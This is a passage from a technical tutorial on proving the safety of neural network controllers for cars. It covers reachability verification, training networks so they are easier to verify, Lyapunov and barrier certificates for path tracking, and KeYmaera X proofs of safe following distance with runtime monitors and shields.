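If a tool returns "unknown", an engineer can split the box of starting states, try another tool, or make a weaker claim that covers a smaller box or a shorter time. Simulations without failures do not justify changing the result to "verified", and the certificate has to list the box that the tool verified. Better tools may take a while to arrive. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 problems, and the tools solved nearly the same set, although JuliaReach became about twice as fast on driving to a goal.

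### Training networks that are easier to prove

The engineer can also train the network to be easier to verify, because networks that drive equally well can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

An early method avoids most of the checking afterwards. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, start from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. In each region of the state space, its output is Kx + b for some fixed K and b. They proceed as follows:

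1. Divide the state space into cells, and the possible values of K and b into groups.
2. For every cell and every group, compute a set that contains all states the vehicle can reach in one step.
3. Mark a cell as unsafe if every group might lead from it into an obstacle or into another unsafe cell. Repeat until no new unsafe cells appear.
4. Train a small network for each remaining cell, and adjust its last layer so that all its values of K and b belong to a group that is safe there.

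The adjustment is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. After the adjustment, the vehicle can only move from a safe cell to another safe cell, so the safety guarantee has no time limit and holds however well the training went. The guarantee does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its goal, which depends on the training and needs a separate check. If that check fails in one cell, the engineer can retrain only that cell's network.

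For a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, Sun and Shoukry used 552 cells and 160 groups. Computing the safe cells took a little over two minutes, and collecting data and training took another 14 minutes. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons, and found starting states from which each one drove the robot into an obstacle. Their own networks, with four hidden neurons per cell, avoided the obstacles from the same starting states. They also used the method to drive a small robotic car, with a bounded disturbance in the model.

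This method guarantees safety only at the sampled moments, so a vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between two of them unless the engineer enlarges the obstacles. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a simple test system, it rose from 69 with two variables to 17,664 with ten, and building the graph of possible moves for the ten-variable case took 2.7 hours. The kinematic model with previous commands has five variables and is probably manageable, but the 16-state model is not.

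Set-based training keeps a single network and makes it less sensitive to its input. Wendl and colleagues replace each training state with a small zonotope around it and compute the set of commands the network could output for states in that zonotope. The training rewards good driving and penalises the width of this set. The network learns to output similar commands for similar states, so the reachable sets grow more slowly in the later proof.

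In the competition, set-based training cut CORA's time on the navigation problem from 412 s to 2.3 s, a factor of about 180. Tools that do not use zonotopes also benefited. CROWN-Reach became six times faster, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for the network with set-based training. In Wendl and colleagues' own tests, another tool, NNV, also succeeded only on that network, although it took 32 minutes.

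With set-based training, a proof could allow for up to nine times as much error in the measured state as with the other methods. For a car, this allowance could cover small errors in a filter's position estimate. Training against individual worst-case errors, a common way to make networks robust, did not improve the proved performance over standard training.

The extra training time is modest. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4.4 s instead of 2.4 s with the faster of two versions. The drawback is a more cautious controller. A drone that had to climb to a given height got there more slowly because its network avoided strong reactions. For driving, this could mean a car that corrects its heading too gently, so the engineer should check how the finished network drives as well as its proof. The proof is still necessary because training only makes success more likely.

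Plessen's search could apply this idea by subtracting points for the width of the command set, which is quick to compute for a network with eight hidden units.

Wendl and colleagues penalise the spread of the network's output at a single moment. Shen and Chou instead penalise the size of the reachable sets over a whole stretch of driving, which the proof depends on. Their tool, DiffReach, passes linear dependence back and forth between the network and the vehicle model without reducing it to intervals. The whole computation is differentiable, so training can use gradients to adjust the network's weights and shrink the sets. Large sets make early training unstable, so Shen and Chou begin with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the stretch.

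They tested this on drones and on a robot arm that pushes an object, not on cars. The trained networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. For six drones connected by springs, with 72 state variables in total, the tool computed 100 steps in 0.2 s. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those from 100,000 simulated runs. A grid with ten values per variable would have 10^72 points. The number of state variables alone therefore does not rule out a proof on a detailed vehicle model, although tyres near the limit of grip and the reset near standstill could still prevent one.

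Long time horizons remain difficult even after such training. For a single drone with a trained controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of the simulated sets over the standard horizon. When the horizon was five times as long, the ratio rose to 18.6. These medians exclude the 42 per cent of cases in which the computed sets grew without bound. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of unbounded cases to 24 per cent.

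## Certifying path tracking without a time limit

A reachability proof covers a stated number of seconds, and the sets it computes tend to grow with every command. A car that follows a road for an hour needs another kind of proof. The usual approach is to find a function of the car's error from its path and show that the closed loop changes the function's value in the right direction from every state in a region.

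### Lateral and heading error

The lateral error e is the distance from the middle of the rear axle to the nearest point on the path, positive when the car is to the left. The heading error ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path's direction at that point, positive when the car points to the left. In the kinematic model with speed v and wheelbase L, on a left-hand bend of radius R,

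e' = v sin ψ,  ψ' = (v/L) tan δ − v cos ψ/(R − e)

The last term is the rate at which the path itself turns, which is zero on a straight road. The position along the path does not appear, so at constant speed and radius the state has two variables instead of three. This makes path tracking one of the easiest driving tasks to certify. If the radius varies, a proof can treat the path's turning as a bounded disturbance.

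### Why the proofs hold for all time

For a Lyapunov function V, the region S consists of all states in a chosen box with V below some limit ρ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions:

- V is zero at zero error and positive everywhere else in S.
- From every state in S, one step leads to a state in the box where V is at most (1 − κ) times its previous value, for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

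Suppose the car starts in S. After one step the car is still in the box and V has not risen, so the car is still in S and the second condition applies again. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. This bound tends to zero, and V is zero only at zero error, so the car converges to the path. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1 per cent of its starting value within 44 steps.

A barrier function B is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and B' must be positive wherever B = 0. A car that starts safely therefore stays safe, because B would have to fall through zero for the car to become unsafe, and B is always increasing at zero.

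The barrier condition concerns only the boundary of the safe region, so it does not prove convergence to the path. A car can satisfy it while weaving forever from one edge of its lane to the other. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained controllers together with barrier functions and found that the controllers usually stayed safe but could be poor at settling on the path.

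The barrier condition also assumes that the command changes continuously. The one-step Lyapunov condition fits a computer that holds each command for a fixed time, but it does not cover the car's motion between samples.

### An example at 10 m/s

Take a car on a straight road at 10 m/s, with the steering law

tan δ = −L(0.01 e + 0.2 ψ)

For small heading errors, sin ψ is almost equal to ψ, so e' = 10ψ and ψ' = −0.1e − 2ψ. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

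e'' + 2e' + e = 0

A car that starts 1 m to the left of the path and parallel to it has a lateral error of (1 + t) exp(−t) metres after t seconds. After 5 s it is 4 cm from the path.

The obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, e² + ψ², fails. If the car is 1 m to the left and points 0.1 rad further left, e² grows faster than ψ² shrinks. A better choice uses q = e + 10ψ, which is roughly the lateral error of a point 10 m ahead of the rear axle on the car's centre line. The equations become e' = q − e and q' = −q. For V = e² + q²,

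V' = 2e(q − e) − 2q² = −V − (e − q)²

This is never greater than −V, so V falls by at least 63 per cent every second.

### The tracking tube

Now suppose a constant disturbance adds 0.01 rad/s to the car's turn rate. A steering offset of 0.15° would do this, as would a bend of 1 km radius that the controller doesn't account for. The heading equation becomes ψ' = −0.1e − 2ψ + 0.01. Both rates are zero at ψ = 0 and e = 0.1 m, so the car settles 0.1 m from the path instead of returning to it.

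A certificate that allows for disturbances therefore has to establish a tracking tube, an invariant set of errors around the path that the car cannot leave under any permitted disturbance. In the example, the tube consists of all states with |e| ≤ 0.1 and |q| ≤ 0.1. With a disturbance w that can vary in any way between −0.01 and 0.01 rad/s, the equation for q is q' = −q + 10w. At the edge e = 0.1, e' = q − 0.1 ≤ 0. At the edge q = 0.1, q' ≤ −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. The same argument applies at the opposite edges, so a car that starts in the tube stays in it. The check also holds without the approximation, because sin ψ is never larger than ψ when ψ is positive.

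The limit on e cannot be narrower, because a constant disturbance brings the car to 0.1 m from the path. The limit on q keeps every point on the car's centre line, from the rear axle to 10 m ahead, within 0.1 m of the path.

The Lyapunov function guarantees only a wider tube, |e| ≤ 0.2 m, because with the disturbance V' is at most −V + 0.2√V, which is negative whenever √V exceeds 0.2. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a general rule for controllers that act in steps. If V falls by a fraction κ at each step and the disturbance adds at most ν, the car stays in the region V ≤ ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ.

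The same calculation covers a network that only approximates the steering law. If the network's tan δ stays within about 0.0027 of the formula throughout the tube, the difference acts like a disturbance of at most 0.01 rad/s. The methods of the previous section can supply this bound on tan δ.

The tube widens in proportion to the disturbance. The simple treatment of delay described earlier allows for a steering error of 2°. For a wheelbase of 2.69 m, this error gives a disturbance of 0.13 rad/s and a tube that extends 1.3 m to either side. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the engineer would have to model the delay more exactly. Finding a disturbance bound that holds on a real car is a separate task.

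### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the error converges to zero. A Lyapunov proof certifies part of it, the set where V is below ρ.

Steering limits restrict this region. On a dry road, the kinematic model is valid up to a lateral acceleration of about 4.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, this corresponds to a turning rate of 0.49 rad/s and, with a wheelbase of 2.69 m, a steering angle of 7.5°. The law in the example commands a turning rate of 0.1e + 2ψ toward the path. If the controller clips its steering at 7.5°, it reaches this limit when the car is parallel to the path and 4.9 m away from it, or on the path and pointing 14° off.

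Clipping never occurs in the region V < 4.8, so the proof holds there. This region includes cars parallel to the path and up to 1.55 m from it, and cars on the path with a heading error of up to 12.5°. Using the exact sin ψ instead of ψ does not change the guaranteed rate, because V' ≤ −V still holds throughout the region.

Outside this region the car may still return, but it needs space because clipped steering gives it a turning radius of at least 20 m. A car heading away from the path at 30° moves at least another 2.7 m sideways before it is parallel to the path, and one heading straight away moves at least 20 m. Because its steering is limited, the car can return without leaving its lane, or the box that a verifier checks, only from some states. Bends make this set of states smaller because following the road uses some of the available turning rate. At 10 m/s, a bend of 40 m radius uses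 half of it.

The region of attraction also depends on friction. *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner* (2023) studies a single-track car model on road segments with a friction coefficient of either 1 or 0.1. The planner chooses speeds and waypoints so that the car enters each segment inside that segment's region of attraction. The learned controller's region was nearly twice as large as that of LQR, a standard method for designing linear controllers.

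### Learning the function

The function V in the example came from a convenient change of variables. For a neural controller, engineers usually train V as well, often as a second network:

1. Train the controller and V together on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training data and retrain.
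4. When the search finds no more, have a verifier check the whole region.

The last step is essential because a search can miss violations. However, some conditions need no check. Yang and colleagues build V from the absolute difference between the network's output and its output at zero error, plus a term that grows with the error, so V is zero at zero error and positive elsewhere for any network weights.

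Training also has to reward a large region, since a tiny region around the path could meet the conditions but be useless. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) adds a term that regulates how quickly V rises with distance from zero error. Yang and colleagues choose states they want the region to include and penalise the network when V is too high there.

Chang and colleagues helped establish this approach and applied it to following a circular path, which became a standard benchmark. They looked for counterexamples with an SMT solver, a program that proves or refutes logical formulas about real numbers, which is thorough but slow. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the published code for the benchmark contained a mistake. The controller always steered straight at zero error, but a car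 needs some steering to stay on a circle. The car therefore could not remain at zero error, and the convergence guarantee was void. Ignoring the 1 km bend in the example has the same effect and leaves the car 10 cm off the path. Later designs subtract the network's output at zero error and add the steering that the circle requires.

Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with a search that takes little compute and follows the gradient towards larger violations. They run the verifier only after training. They also corrected a weakness in earlier methods, which required V to fall throughout a box and then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. In one of their examples, every state in a square moves straight towards the centre, so the whole square is invariant, but the older method certifies only the circle inside it, which is 79 per cent of the area. The new condition requires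 each state in the box either to have V ≥ ρ, which puts it outside the claimed region, or to move to a state in the box with a lower V.

### How large the certified regions are

The verified domains for path following have grown. Chang and colleagues used a disc of radius 1.5 in the two errors. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) used a disc of radius 0.8, with vehicle equations learned from data. Yang and colleagues used a box from −3 to 3 in both errors. α,β-CROWN, the verifier described in the tutorial, checked their path-tracking controller in 39 s.

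In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) put the verifier's own bounds into the training objective, so that the network learns to satisfy the condition over whole boxes of states. According to the tutorial, a network trained this way for a simulated drone was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Li and colleagues (2025) aim for the exact region of attraction. They train V towards a function that adds up the error along the car's whole future trajectory and compresses the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the car never converges, the total is infinite and the value is 1, so the region of attraction is exactly the set of states with a value below 1. Training uses states from inside and outside the current estimate, and the training box grows to include the trajectories that converge.

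They compared the three methods on the circular path, with five training runs each. The table gives the average certified area, measured as lateral error times heading error.

| Method | Turning rate up to 1.68 rad/s | Turning rate up to 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 122.0 | 73.8 |

The comparison somewhat favours the newest method, because Yang and colleagues' region was confined to a box with an area of 36 and could never have reached 122. But the steering limit has a clear effect, since cutting the turning rate by 40 per cent reduced the certified area by about 40 per cent for both Yang's and Li's methods.

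A larger area may not matter much for driving on roads. If the lengths are in metres and the region covers one full turn of headings, an area of 122 means an average width of 19 m, far wider than a lane. A narrow tube with a realistic disturbance bound would be more useful.

In the benchmark's equations, Li and colleagues give the rate at which the path turns relative to the car as cos ψ/(R/v − sin ψ), whereas geometry gives v cos ψ/(R − e). The two agree at zero error, but in the printed version the lateral error e has no effect on the heading, and the denominator subtracts a pure number from a time. A certificate for a car on a circular path would need the geometric version. The benchmark also limits the steering angle but not how fast it changes. A rate limit would add the previous command as a third state variable.

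Verifying the continuous-time condition took about 4 s for either steering limit, compared with 114 and 142 s with the solver dReal. Verification is much slower with more state variables, and took 21 hours for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. Conditions for controllers that act in steps seem easier to verify, since they need no derivative of V. Yang and colleagues verified one for a drone with six state variables in 1.1 hours. Either method can probably verify a kinematic car with a steering rate limit.

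Li and colleagues' certificate excludes a small set around zero error, where their V need not be exactly zero. The proof shows that the car enters this set in finite time and stays there. The set makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region, so for driving, staying in it is almost as good as converging to zero error.

### Training for an invariant set

If the car only has to stay near the path, engineers can first choose a tube around the path and then train the network to keep the car inside it. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) does this for polytopes, which are sets with flat faces.

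A plain box does not work for systems like a car. In the box |e| ≤ 0.1 and |ψ| ≤ 0.01, a car at the corner e = 0.1, ψ = 0.01 is moving outwards at 0.1 m/s, and steering cannot change that immediately, so it leaves the box. The tube in the example avoids this by limiting e + 10ψ instead of ψ, which tilts two of its sides.

Harapanahalli and Coogan compute, for each face of the polytope, an interval that contains every speed at which the closed loop can move through that face. If every interval contains only inward speeds, the polytope is invariant. The check is so fast that they repeat it at every training step and penalise any face that fails.

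For a Segway model with three state variables and 2 per cent uncertainty in each parameter, training took 11.4 s after 139 s of setup. An earlier method took 2,758 s, but its certified region was about 100 times larger. The new method fixes the polytope's shape in advance, which probably explains part of the difference. It also works with many more variables, and training took 17 minutes in the largest test, which had 56.

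### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one motion, such as following a given circle. A car that follows many different planned trajectories would need a new function for each. A contraction metric avoids this by proving that any two trajectories of the closed loop within a region approach each other. If the planned trajectory is also a trajectory of the closed loop, every other trajectory in the region converges to it.

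The metric is a matrix M(x) that defines small distances near each state x. The closed loop is contracting if each step shrinks the distance between any two nearby states by at least a fixed fraction. Checking nearby pairs is enough because a chain of nearby states can connect two distant ones, and each step shortens every link.

In the example, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the error, e'' + 2e' + e = 0, even if the same disturbance acts on both cars. Under a steady disturbance of 0.01 rad/s, both cars therefore converge to the same line, 0.1 m beside the path.

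The proof has to cover pairs of states, so the verifier works with twice as many variables, four instead of two for path tracking on the kinematic model. The engineer also has to prove first that the region is invariant, as the tutorial explains. For a single road at constant speed, a Lyapunov function is less work.

### Barriers with uncertified patches

When the verifier can certify most of a boundary but not all of it, Qin and colleagues call the result an almost-barrier function. They certified 91 per cent of the boundary in TORCS, a racing simulator with detailed vehicle physics, compared with the 99 per cent on the kinematic model and 86 per cent on the single-track model described earlier. The TORCS car drove at 20 m/s, and the 587 rounds of retraining took more than seven hours.

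An uncertified patch removes the guarantee for every trajectory that might reach it. The percentage measures boundary area, not how often cars reach the patch. In the example, a steady disturbance of 0.01 rad/s drives the car from every start in the tube towards the same corner, e = 0.1 and q = 0.1. If the uncertified patch lies at that corner, no start in the tube has a guarantee, even if the other 99 per cent of the boundary is certified.

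The patch may also be harmless, and uncertified only because the bounds were too loose. Either way, the engineer knows where it is. Qin and colleagues compute which states could reach a patch within 50 time steps in the sharpest bends, so that a runtime monitor can warn a human driver.

Even the certified parts depend on assumptions. Qin and colleagues use sampled simulations to estimate how the vehicle's motion varies within each cell, and assume the remaining error is negligible. On the two more detailed models, where the barrier uses only lateral and heading error, they fill in the other variables from the most similar recorded state. A car with the same two errors but a different sideways velocity could therefore cross a boundary marked as certified.

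For simple models, newer methods by Yang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues verify the whole certified region for path following, with no uncertified patches on the boundary. None of their benchmarks is a car model with tyres, but one result suggests that such a proof may be possible. To prove invariance alone, the verifier needs to check only a thin band around the boundary. Li and colleagues did this in 58 hours for a drone with six state variables, one more than Qin's single-track model.

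### A machine-checked proof for an off-road vehicle

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues take a different approach for the MRZR, an off-road vehicle that the US Army has fitted for autonomous driving. They prove which commands are safe and check during the drive whether the network's output is one of them, so the network itself can be imperfect.

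The vehicle must reach a waypoint with a given heading and without exceeding a given speed. Kopylov and colleagues describe the vehicle by its speed and two turning centres, the points around which it would circle at full left and full right lock. It has reached the waypoint when both centres are close to their target positions. In these coordinates, the conditions for a safe state become lines and circles. For example, a vehicle that turns left and then right at full lock drives along two touching circles, whose centres are two turning radii apart. If the current left centre is closer than that to the target right centre, the vehicle can no longer reach the waypoint with this manoeuvre.

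They prove two statements in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step with a core of about 2,000 lines of code:

- A safe command keeps a vehicle that is in a safe state in a safe state.
- Every safe state in which the vehicle has not yet reached the waypoint has at least one safe command.

Together these allow the vehicle to continue safely for as long as necessary. A second tool turns the proof into a runtime monitor, which replaces any unsafe network command with a safe one. "Safe" here means that the waypoint remains reachable. The proof does not cover obstacles, and it puts few constraints on the route to the waypoint.

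The proof uses a simplified model in which the vehicle is a point on flat ground, its steering changes instantly, and the controller can act at any moment. Instant steering matters most for tight manoeuvres, because the modelled vehicle can switch from full left to full right lock in no time. The car in Plessen's 2018 paper would need 4 s to do this, and would travel 20 m in that time at 5 m/s. Kopylov and colleagues report that the monitor works well with a simulated bicycle model, which also steers instantly, but that the formal model needs more work to match the real vehicle.

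## Adding another car and proving that distance is kept

So far, another car has appeared only in the competition's cruise-control problem, where the proofs cover 5 s. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car can keep its distance from another car on a trip of any length, and uses the proof to test two neural networks. The study responds to the ABZ 2025 conference challenge, which came with a written specification of highway driving and the highway-env simulator.

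### Two cars in one lane

Both cars drive forwards along one straight lane, so the model needs no steering or tyres. Apart from limits on acceleration, it has five constants:

- L is the length of a car.
- V is the highest speed either car can reach.
- B is the hardest braking either car is capable of.
- b is the braking that the own car can always rely on. It is at most B.
- T is the longest time between two decisions by the own car's controller.

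The front car may brake or speed up at any moment, even unreasonably. The controlled car can react only when its controller runs, which may happen at irregular intervals of up to T seconds.

### The safe distance

Let v be the own car's speed, w the front car's speed, and the gap the distance from one front bumper to the other. The cars touch when the gap shrinks to L. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels another v²/(2b) before it stops. In the worst case the front car brakes at B. If both cars brake now, the gap after both have stopped is

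M = gap + w²/(2B) − v²/(2b)

and the condition for safety is M > L.

It is not obvious that comparing the stopping points is enough, because the cars could touch while they are still moving. Two steps rule this out. The first is that M cannot fall while the own car brakes at b or harder. The gap changes at the rate w − v. The front car's stopping distance shrinks at a rate of at most w, and the own car's shrinks at a rate of at least v. Adding these up gives

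M' ≥ (w − v) − w + v = 0

For the second step, suppose the gap has shrunk to exactly L. M is still above L, so the front car's stopping distance is longer than the own car's. Since b is no greater than B, this is possible only if the front car is faster, which means the gap is already growing.

A controller that only ever brakes is not much use, so the condition also has to cover holding speed and accelerating. If the controller commands an acceleration a, the car may have to keep it for T seconds before it can brake. In that time it covers vT + aT²/2, and its speed changes by aT, which also changes the braking distance that follows. Together these use up

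(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

of the margin. The command is safe if M exceeds L by more than this amount. A separate formula covers gentle braking that stops the car within T seconds.

Take two cars 5 m long, both driving at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s. The front car can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs at least 90 m to stop. If the own car's guaranteed braking is only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m, plus the 30 m it covers during the reaction time. The gap must therefore exceed 5 + 30 + 150 − 90 = 95 m. If the own car's guaranteed braking is 5 m/s², both braking distances are 90 m and a gap of 35 m suffices. The table gives the gap that each command requires.

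| Command for the next second | Sure of 3 m/s² | Sure of 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 65 m | 5 m |
| Hold speed | 95 m | 35 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 117 m | 48 m |

In this example the brakes matter more than the reaction time. Halving the reaction time shortens the required distance by 15 m, while raising the guaranteed braking by 2 m/s² shortens it by 60 m. The competition's cruise-control rule, 10 m plus 1.4 times the speed, requires 52 m at this speed, which is enough to hold speed with the better brakes but far too little with the weaker ones.

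The result also depends on a guess about how hard the front car can brake. The car in Plessen (2018) brakes at 7.3 m/s². If the front car can brake that hard, the distance rises from 95 m to 123 m.

### Why the proof has no time limit

Suppose M > L when the controller makes a decision. It can brake, in which case M does not fall, or choose another command that passes the test, in which case M is still above L when the controller next runs. Either way, the next decision starts with M > L and with braking still available. The same argument applies to every later decision, so M > L holds at each one, however many there are.

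The trip has to start in a state with M > L. From some other states a crash is unavoidable, so no controller could satisfy the claim there. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked and lethal at high speed. If a car's guaranteed braking is only 3 m/s², even a 60 m gap at 30 m/s is too short to ensure that it stops in time.

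Prebet and colleagues checked the argument in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the previous section. The main proof for a car behind another takes about 21,000 steps and ran in 15 s. It treats L, V, B, b and T as symbols, so it holds for any values that fit the assumptions. For a car with weaker brakes, the engineer only inserts a new b, whereas a reachability proof for particular numbers, such as those in the competition, has to be repeated. The braking and the reaction time may also vary during the trip, as long as they stay within their bounds.

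They also prove the case in which the controlled car is in front. To an observer moving at the top speed V, both cars seem to drive backwards, so the same argument works with braking and accelerating swapped, and the fallback is to speed up. When one vehicle is ahead and another is close behind, the two fallbacks, braking and speeding up, conflict. The proofs do not resolve this conflict because they involve only one other car at a time.

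Finding M took some insight into the problem, but for other systems a computer can search for a suitable set of states. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compute a set from which some permitted command always brings the system back into the set at the next sampling time and keeps it in the safe region in between. As with M, checking one control period is enough to show safety for all time. They then pass the result to KeYmaera X, because reachability tools cannot fully rule out violations caused by their own rounding. One of their two examples is a point mass pushed back and forth along a line, which has the same physics as a car in a single lane. For that example they compared the final sets by eye in a plot instead of checking them formally, though they supply the rule for the formal check.

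### From the proof to a test of the network

The proof is about a set of permitted commands, which the literature calls a control envelope. VerSAILLE, a method Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024, can extend the proof to a network. It checks whether the network chooses a permitted command in every state where the proof works, here those with M > L. If so, the proof applies to the network, again for trips of any length.

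The tool examines the network once over all relevant inputs, so it avoids the sets that grow from step to step in reachability analysis.

The highway networks have three outputs, one each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car carries out the command with the largest output. Braking is always permitted when M > L. The test therefore looks for two kinds of mistake:

- Holding speed has the largest output, but the gap is too small for holding speed.
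- Accelerating has the largest output, but the gap is too small for accelerating.

In the example with weaker brakes, a network that holds its speed at a gap of 80 m fails the test because the car it controls is no longer guaranteed to stop in time if the front car brakes fully at that moment. It fails even though the car has not crashed and won't if the front car keeps driving.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the braking distances contain squared speeds, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which handles polynomials. When a proof fails, NCubeV can also list every region of inputs in which the network makes a mistake, while many tools stop at the first counterexample.

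### Two networks that failed

Prebet and colleagues trained the first network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, in the simulator's standard traffic. It never crashed in 1,000 test runs in the same traffic, but NCubeV then found 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in standard traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them.

They also ran 1,000 simulations from states with M > L in which the front car braked hard and the car controlled by the network had only its guaranteed braking. The network's car crashed in 996 of them.

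They changed the training for the second network so that four in five runs started in states with M > L, and a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with network size. They also assumed that the controlled car can always brake at the full 5 m/s². This makes the task easier, as the drop from 95 m to 35 m in the example shows, so the improvement is not due to the new training alone.

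| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, standard traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions in which the network chooses an unsafe command. Both results are correct because they cover different states. By the sampling bound, 1,000 runs without a crash mean a crash rate of at most 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for starts that the simulator draws. The verifier searches every state that satisfies the conditions, including those the simulator draws rarely or never. If the simulator never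 produces a fast car close behind a slow one, for example, more runs would not reveal a mistake there.

The number of regions is a poor measure of how often the network fails, because it depends partly on how the verifier divides the inputs, and one large region can matter more than a thousand tiny ones. The drop from 14,917 to 11,059 doesn't measure progress either, since the second test had more cars and different brakes. The crashes are better evidence, because thousands of them started in states from which the proof guarantees that braking would have been enough.

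The tests with more than two cars also assume that each car is faster than the one behind it. This keeps the front car from hitting another car, but it means the tests don't cover the tail of a traffic jam.

### Faults in the simulator

The training environment is partly responsible. Prebet and colleagues found several places where the simulator did not match the specification they had modelled.

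The worst mismatch was in the brake command. In the specification, braking slows the car. In the configuration supplied with the challenge, the command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then moves the car's speed towards the target. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s. "Brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car accelerates. The command to go faster can slow the car down in the same way. Proofs about the specification therefore don't apply to networks trained with these commands, so Prebet and colleagues switched to direct commands and trained new networks.

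The simulated traffic was also too gentle. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from congestion research, and seldom brake hard. The first network's training included hardly any emergency stops, which probably explains most of its 996 crashes. The simulator also always gave the own car full braking power, although the specification guarantees less, and it seems to start its runs from a small part of the possible states.

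Prebet and colleagues replayed the second network's crashes with the own car braking from the start, which should always prevent a collision according to their proof. The simulated cars still collided in 181 cases in standard traffic and 40 with a braking front car.

The cause was the simulator's time step. The simulator uses Euler's method, which treats the speed as constant during each step. If each step uses the speed at its beginning and there are ten steps a second, a car braking at 5 m/s² rolls 91.5 m instead of 90 m from 30 m/s, and 10.5 m instead of 10 m from 10 m/s. A fast car behind a slow one therefore ends up a metre closer than it should, and if the proof leaves less than a metre to spare, the simulator reports a crash. Shorter time steps removed these false crashes, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network's commands remained.

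Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator as supplied is "no reliable basis" for training safe networks. They treated the model as correct because the challenge had a written specification to check it against. Many projects have none, and then a mismatch shows only that either the model or the simulator is wrong. An engineer should run the same commands through both before training and compare the results, which in this case would have revealed the mismatch in the brake command within ten minutes.

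### Monitors and shields

A network that fails the test can still drive the car if a second program checks each command before the car carries it out. The program checks the same condition as the test, but only for the current state. This takes a few multiplications and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

Prebet and colleagues built two versions, a runtime monitor and a shield. The monitor falls back to braking when the network's chosen command fails the check. The shield checks all three commands and picks the permitted one that the network ranks highest. Suppose the car with weaker brakes has a gap of 100 m, and the network ranks accelerating first and holding speed second. Accelerating needs a gap of 117 m, so neither version allows it. The monitor brakes, while the shield holds the speed, which needs only 95 m.

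They tested both on the first network, again with 1,000 runs in each kind of traffic. The reward is the simulator's score for a drive.

| Front car | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Brakes hard | 5.44, 99.6% crashed | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In standard traffic, the monitor reduces the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield has no measurable effect on it. This fits their design, since the monitor has only one alternative to the network's choice. The shield kept the car's speed constant in 6.3 per cent of all time steps, which the monitor never did. When the front car brakes hard, there are few options, and the two score the same.

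The theory of shields explains why the shield does so well. Cano and colleagues call a shield minimally interfering if it forbids a command exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee, and if it leaves at least one permitted command in every state it lets the car enter. If the shield must also limit jerk for passenger comfort, it cannot go straight to full braking, so it must step in earlier. Cano and colleagues also prove that a shield must store one past position to limit speed, two to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk.

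The crash-free runs are tests, and the proof covers them only where the simulator behaves like the model. A strict shield would also check for this and switch itself off when the other car does something the model excludes. In highway-env it would have been off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the state satisfies M > L and the other basic conditions. They also loosened the speed limits in this check because the simulator occasionally produces speeds below zero or above V.

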